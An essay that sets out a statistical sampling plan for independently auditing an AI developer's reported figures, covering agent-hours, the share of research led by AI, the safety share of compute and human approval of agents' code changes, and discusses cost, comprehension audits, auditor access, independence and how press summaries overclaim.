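An auditor could test four figures in a developer's quarterly report with about 1,800 hours of reading, roughly three months' work for four people. If the auditor used the plan below on many such reports, sampling error would lead to a false statement about one or more of the four figures in at most 5% of the reports. Mistakes by the readers would add to that error rate.

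The developer and its numbers are invented, but their scale is realistic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agent-hours at the company outnumbered employees' hours by six to one. At that ratio, a developer with 4,000 employees would log 12 million agent-hours in a quarter. The invented developer reports four things:

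- Its agents worked 12 million hours.
- AI led 29% of its research tasks.
- Safety research used 10% of its compute.
- A person approved at least 99% of the changes that agents made to its code.

### Confidence in four figures at once

If the auditor makes four statements at 95% confidence each, each has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as the sum, 20%, so the auditor can claim only 80% confidence that all four are right.

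The auditor can correct for this by dividing the 5% risk equally among the four statements, as with four quarterly reports. This is called the Bonferroni correction. Each statement then gets 98.75% confidence, and the smallest clean sample for a 5% tolerable rate again rises from 59 items to 86. If the same four figures appear every quarter and the auditor wants 95% confidence in all sixteen statements for the year, the minimum is 113 items.

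This plan gives a separate conclusion on each figure because most readers will want to quote one figure on its own. An all-or-nothing verdict on the whole report wouldn't need the correction.

### The plan

| Figure | Sampling unit | Sampling frame | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | An hour | The agent log and, separately, the model servers' records | Random hours, with Gaffke's bound for partial errors | Times of requests to the model, scheduler records |
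| Share led by AI | A task | A task list, fixed before the draw | A classifier labels every task, and two people label a sample | Original logs, messages, the researcher's account |
| Safety share of compute | A GPU-hour | Scheduler jobs that the developer counts as safety research | Random GPU-hours | Project plans, code and results |
| Human approval | A change | The code repository's list of changes | Attribute sampling | Sign-in records, messages, the approver's account |

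Testing the agent-hours total takes two samples, one from the log to check for overstatement and one from the model servers' records to check for missing work. The auditor will accept up to 5% of either error, so the true total can be anywhere from 11.4 million to 12.7 million. Each sample can use the full 1.25% risk, because the true total can't be both below and above that range.

For the share led by AI, the auditor wants a margin of ±3 percentage points. Suppose a trial shows that the classifier and the human readers disagree on 10% of tasks. At 98.75% confidence the multiplier is 2.498 instead of the usual 1.96, so the sample size is

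n = 2.498² × 0.10 / 0.03² = 693

or 700 in round numbers. Without the classifier, people would have to label about 1,430 tasks.

For compute, the auditor first checks the total against invoices and chip counters, then samples only the jobs that the developer counts as safety research, because the developer may have overstated them. If at most a tenth of the GPU-hours in those jobs belong elsewhere, a claimed share of 10% is really at least 9%. That share still doesn't measure effort. Anthropic cautions, according to IT之家, that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model.

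The tolerable deviation rate for approvals is 1%. Missing evidence counts as a deviation, so the developer has to keep its sign-in records until the audit ends.

### What would the reading cost?

The times in this table are assumptions, and a trial on a few dozen items would soon correct them.

| Sample | Items | Errors allowed | Time per item | Reading hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours from the agent log | 160 | 2 | 30 minutes | 80 |
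| Hours from the model servers | 160 | 2 | 30 minutes | 80 |
| Tasks | 700 | – | 45 minutes for each of two readers, plus 100 hours for settling disputes | 1,150 |
| GPU-hours of safety research | 124 | 5 | 1 hour for each of two readers | 248 |
| Changes | 810 | 2 | 20 minutes | 270 |
| **Total** | **1,954** | | | **1,828** |

Estimating the share of work led by AI takes 63% of the reading, and this figure depends more on the readers' judgement than any other. A developer that wanted a cheaper audit could drop it or define it by something that software records.

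Writing the rules, running trials and matching the records to each other might take another 400 hours, for a total of about 2,230. METR's assessment of Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 1,100 hours, so this plan needs about twice the effort. At an assumed $200 an hour, it would cost about $450,000 a quarter. That is a lot for a nonprofit, but an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile of model use generates output worth about as much each quarter, at the prices outside customers pay.

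Reading would take about 1,240 hours at 95% confidence for each figure separately. Joint confidence in all four figures adds nearly 50% to that. Because a task takes so long to read, the auditor could save about 250 of the extra hours by dividing the risk unequally, with 3.5% for the task share and 0.5% for each of the other three figures.

Using smaller samples to save time would be a mistake, because an acceptable report would fail more often. Suppose the developer's records are good but not perfect: 0.5% of hours are wrong in each direction, 2% of the safety GPU-hours belong elsewhere, and 0.1% of changes have no approval. With the samples in the table, the report would have a 17% chance of failing at least one of the four pass-or-fail tests. Samples of 125, 125, 94 and 636, which allow one, one, three and one errors respectively, would give the same protection against a bad report and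 save about 150 hours, but they would raise that chance to 42%.

If the auditor found four unapproved changes among the 810, the test would fail, but the report could still say "at least 98.6%".

### How precise is Anthropic's 26%?

The same reasoning can test a published figure. The margin of ±0.7 percentage points on Anthropic's 26% holds only if its 15,000 tasks were independent draws. According to IT之家, Claude studied how the tasks were done, and a separate Claude model then graded the level of automation. If each of the 378 finest categories received a single grade and counted equally, the sample would really contain 378 items, and the margin would be

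1.96 × √(0.26 × 0.74 / 378) = ±4.4 percentage points

If some categories count for more than others, the margin is wider still. The effective number of categories is roughly

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight of category i. With weights whose standard deviation equals their average, 378 categories are worth only 189, and the margin grows to ±6.3 points. An auditor would therefore ask Anthropic for the weights before calculating anything.

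The margin of ±4.4 is arguably too wide because it treats the categories as a random sample from a larger set of kinds of work. If the categories already cover everything Anthropic's researchers do, the only sampling error left is the chance that the tasks collected for a category misrepresent it.

Rating error could easily matter more than any of this, since a slightly generous grader could add about six points. To find out, people would have to regrade some of the work without seeing Claude's answers. There are only 378 categories, so they could regrade all of them. Two readers spending an hour each on every category would need 756 hours in total, though an hour might be too short for a category that contains very different tasks.

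IT之家 also reports that the share was below 1% in February, so if the grading was consistent, Claude's role has clearly grown a great deal. A six-point difference in the August figure still matters, because people are already extrapolating from these data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 50% in just under six more months. If the true figure for August was 20%, the line takes more than nine months to get there.

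### Testing whether people understand the work

A sample of approvals can show that a person approved a change, but not that they understood it. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce, so people presumably approve many changes after reading much less than the full output.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports signs of this in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the share of code changes with no detectable use of AI that another person formally reviewed stayed at about 80%, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines on those changes fell by more than half. For changes written with AI, the comment rate fell to 36% of the 2024 level. Reviewers may have been paying less attention, although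 people were also submitting far more code, and long changes may need fewer comments per line. Either way, a developer's approval rate could hold steady while reviews became less thorough.

Their proposal is the closest published match to the plan above. In a comprehension audit, outside auditors choose a research contribution, such as a finished experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it without telling the people responsible. They then call those people at short notice to a meeting of about 90 minutes, where the contributors have to explain the work without help from AI. The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the developer has to pause the release of anything that depends on the contribution until it has fixed the problem.

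Auditors may pick contributions that look risky, but Bodkin and colleagues want some audits chosen by random or stratified sampling, with their results reported separately. Auditors can't drop a contribution selected this way. The table shows how many random audits it takes to find at least one failure.

| True failure rate | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
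| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These sample sizes come from discovery sampling, applied here to people's understanding. They suit the general loss of understanding across a company that Bodkin and colleagues worry about, because a small sample will usually reveal a widespread problem.

Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits. They estimate that it would take the auditors about 1,000 hours and the developer's staff 150, not counting the time to set up access. Each audit would take an auditor team about 45 hours, compared with 20 minutes for checking an approval. That time limits how many audits can be done, and so what the results can show. If all 22 contributions passed, up to 13% of the developer's contributions could still fail, at 95% confidence. Lowering that figure to 5% would take 59 audits and almost 2,700 hours.

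The pilot would be most useful for measuring whether the grading is reliable, since nobody has yet tried the rules on real research. Bodkin and colleagues want two auditors to agree on at least 90% of their ratings, but that target is too easy, because two auditors who each passed a random 95% of topics would meet it by luck. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be a better measure, though the pilot would need enough weak contributions to calculate it.

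An auditor with limited money could combine the two approaches by checking 810 approvals and holding a few comprehension audits. The auditor should pick the contributions for those audits from a separate list of contributions, because picking them through the sampled changes would favour large ones.

### Would today's access be enough?

Outside evaluators have more access than they did a year ago. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR now has access like an employee's and will publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Bodkin and colleagues report that OpenAI has committed to giving outside assessors similar access.

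Employees can open sessions and question researchers, so this kind of access would probably allow most of the reading. Six people have about 3,000 working hours in a quarter, enough for the plan if they did little else. They would still need a frozen copy of the log, the scheduler's and servers' records to compare it with, and a random draw that the developer can't influence.

For METR's earlier assessment, Anthropic mostly provided summaries its staff had already prepared. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the material, which includes metrics on training, compute in each area, benchmark scores, forecasts and interviews. Lorica notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. An auditor can learn a great deal from summaries but can't draw a random session from them.

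Proposed standards for outside assessors differ in how much access they require. AEF-1, a voluntary checklist from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers access to AI systems, data and documentation. Bodkin and colleagues point out that it doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who wrote it, so it wouldn't be enough here. They also describe a scale from *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and others published in January 2026. It runs from AAL-1 (limited assurance) to AAL-4 (very high assurance). The sampling plan would need at least AAL-2, where auditors start to get deep access for months and can interview staff about how things work in practice.

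A good test requires more than access to records. Evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, cited by EconoTimes. Random sampling helps make a test repeatable because a second team with the same records and random seed would open the same items, so any difference in the results would come from how the teams read them.

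Independence is the harder problem. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for its assessment, but few organisations could do $450,000 of work every quarter for free. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid reporting bad news. Bodkin and colleagues regard mandatory audits, in which the developer doesn't choose the auditor, as a strong answer. Until a government requires such audits, a contract for several years would at least prevent a developer from dropping the auditor after one quarter of bad findings.

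### What can the auditor publish?

Redactions can remove little or nearly everything of interest. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. METR's November assessment of Anthropic was heavily redacted. It included a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss, but METR found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

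A sampling audit can avoid much of this if both sides agree before the draw on what the auditor will publish. That should include the size of each sample, the number of deviations, the limits calculated from them and the number of items the auditor couldn't examine. None of these would help a competitor train a model. Total GPU-hours might help one, since Anthropic treats compute as commercially sensitive, but the auditor can publish the safety share without that figure.

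The auditor must be able to read every selected item, however secret, and must count any withheld item as a deviation. Otherwise, a developer could keep its worst sessions out of the audit by putting them in its most secret projects. If the developer withheld 2% of the 810 changes as confidential, the auditor would count those 16 as deviations, and the upper limit on the deviation rate would be about 3.4%, far above the tolerable 1%.

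Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for sensitive metrics, such as the distribution of compute, and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. An auditor could then sign a full report for the government and a shorter one for the public. The shorter report should state whether its conclusions match those of the full one.

### What could an auditor sign?

Suppose the results for the invented developer are good. One of the 160 hours from the log is wrong, and none of the 160 from the servers is missing. Three of the 124 GPU-hours weren't safety research, and one of the 810 changes had no approval. The human labels lower the estimated share of tasks led by AI from 29% to 27%. The auditor could sign this conclusion:

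> We tested four figures in the developer's report for July to September against the written rules in the appendix. The developer finalized its records before a public draw selected the items, and it gave us every selected item. We conclude that agents worked between 11.4 million and 12.7 million hours, that at least 9% of compute went to safety research as the appendix defines it, and that a person approved at least 99% of agents' code changes. We estimate that AI led 27% of tasks, plus or minus 3 percentage points. Our two readers disagreed on 10% of the tasks they read, and the estimate could have been anywhere from 22% to 32% depending on how we settled those disagreements. Sampling error would make at least one of our statements about these four figures false in no more than 5% of reports produced by this method. That percentage does not cover mistakes in our reading or work missing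 from all of the developer's records. We did not test whether the people who approved changes understood them, and our samples would probably miss rare or concealed events.

The wording is clumsy in places, and a press office would be tempted to shorten it to something like this:

> Independent auditors have confirmed with 95% confidence that the developer's figures are accurate. AI leads 29% of the developer's research, 10% of its compute makes AI safer, and humans oversee at least 99% of what its agents do.

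Every part of the short version claims too much. It treats 95% as the probability that the figures are right, but 95% is a property of the sampling method. The auditor's own estimate for AI-led work was 27%, and it applied to tasks under one particular rule. Nobody tested whether the safety research made anything safer. The last claim is the most misleading, because the auditor sampled only changes to code. Agents also read files, start jobs and send messages, and a person may have seen hardly any of that.
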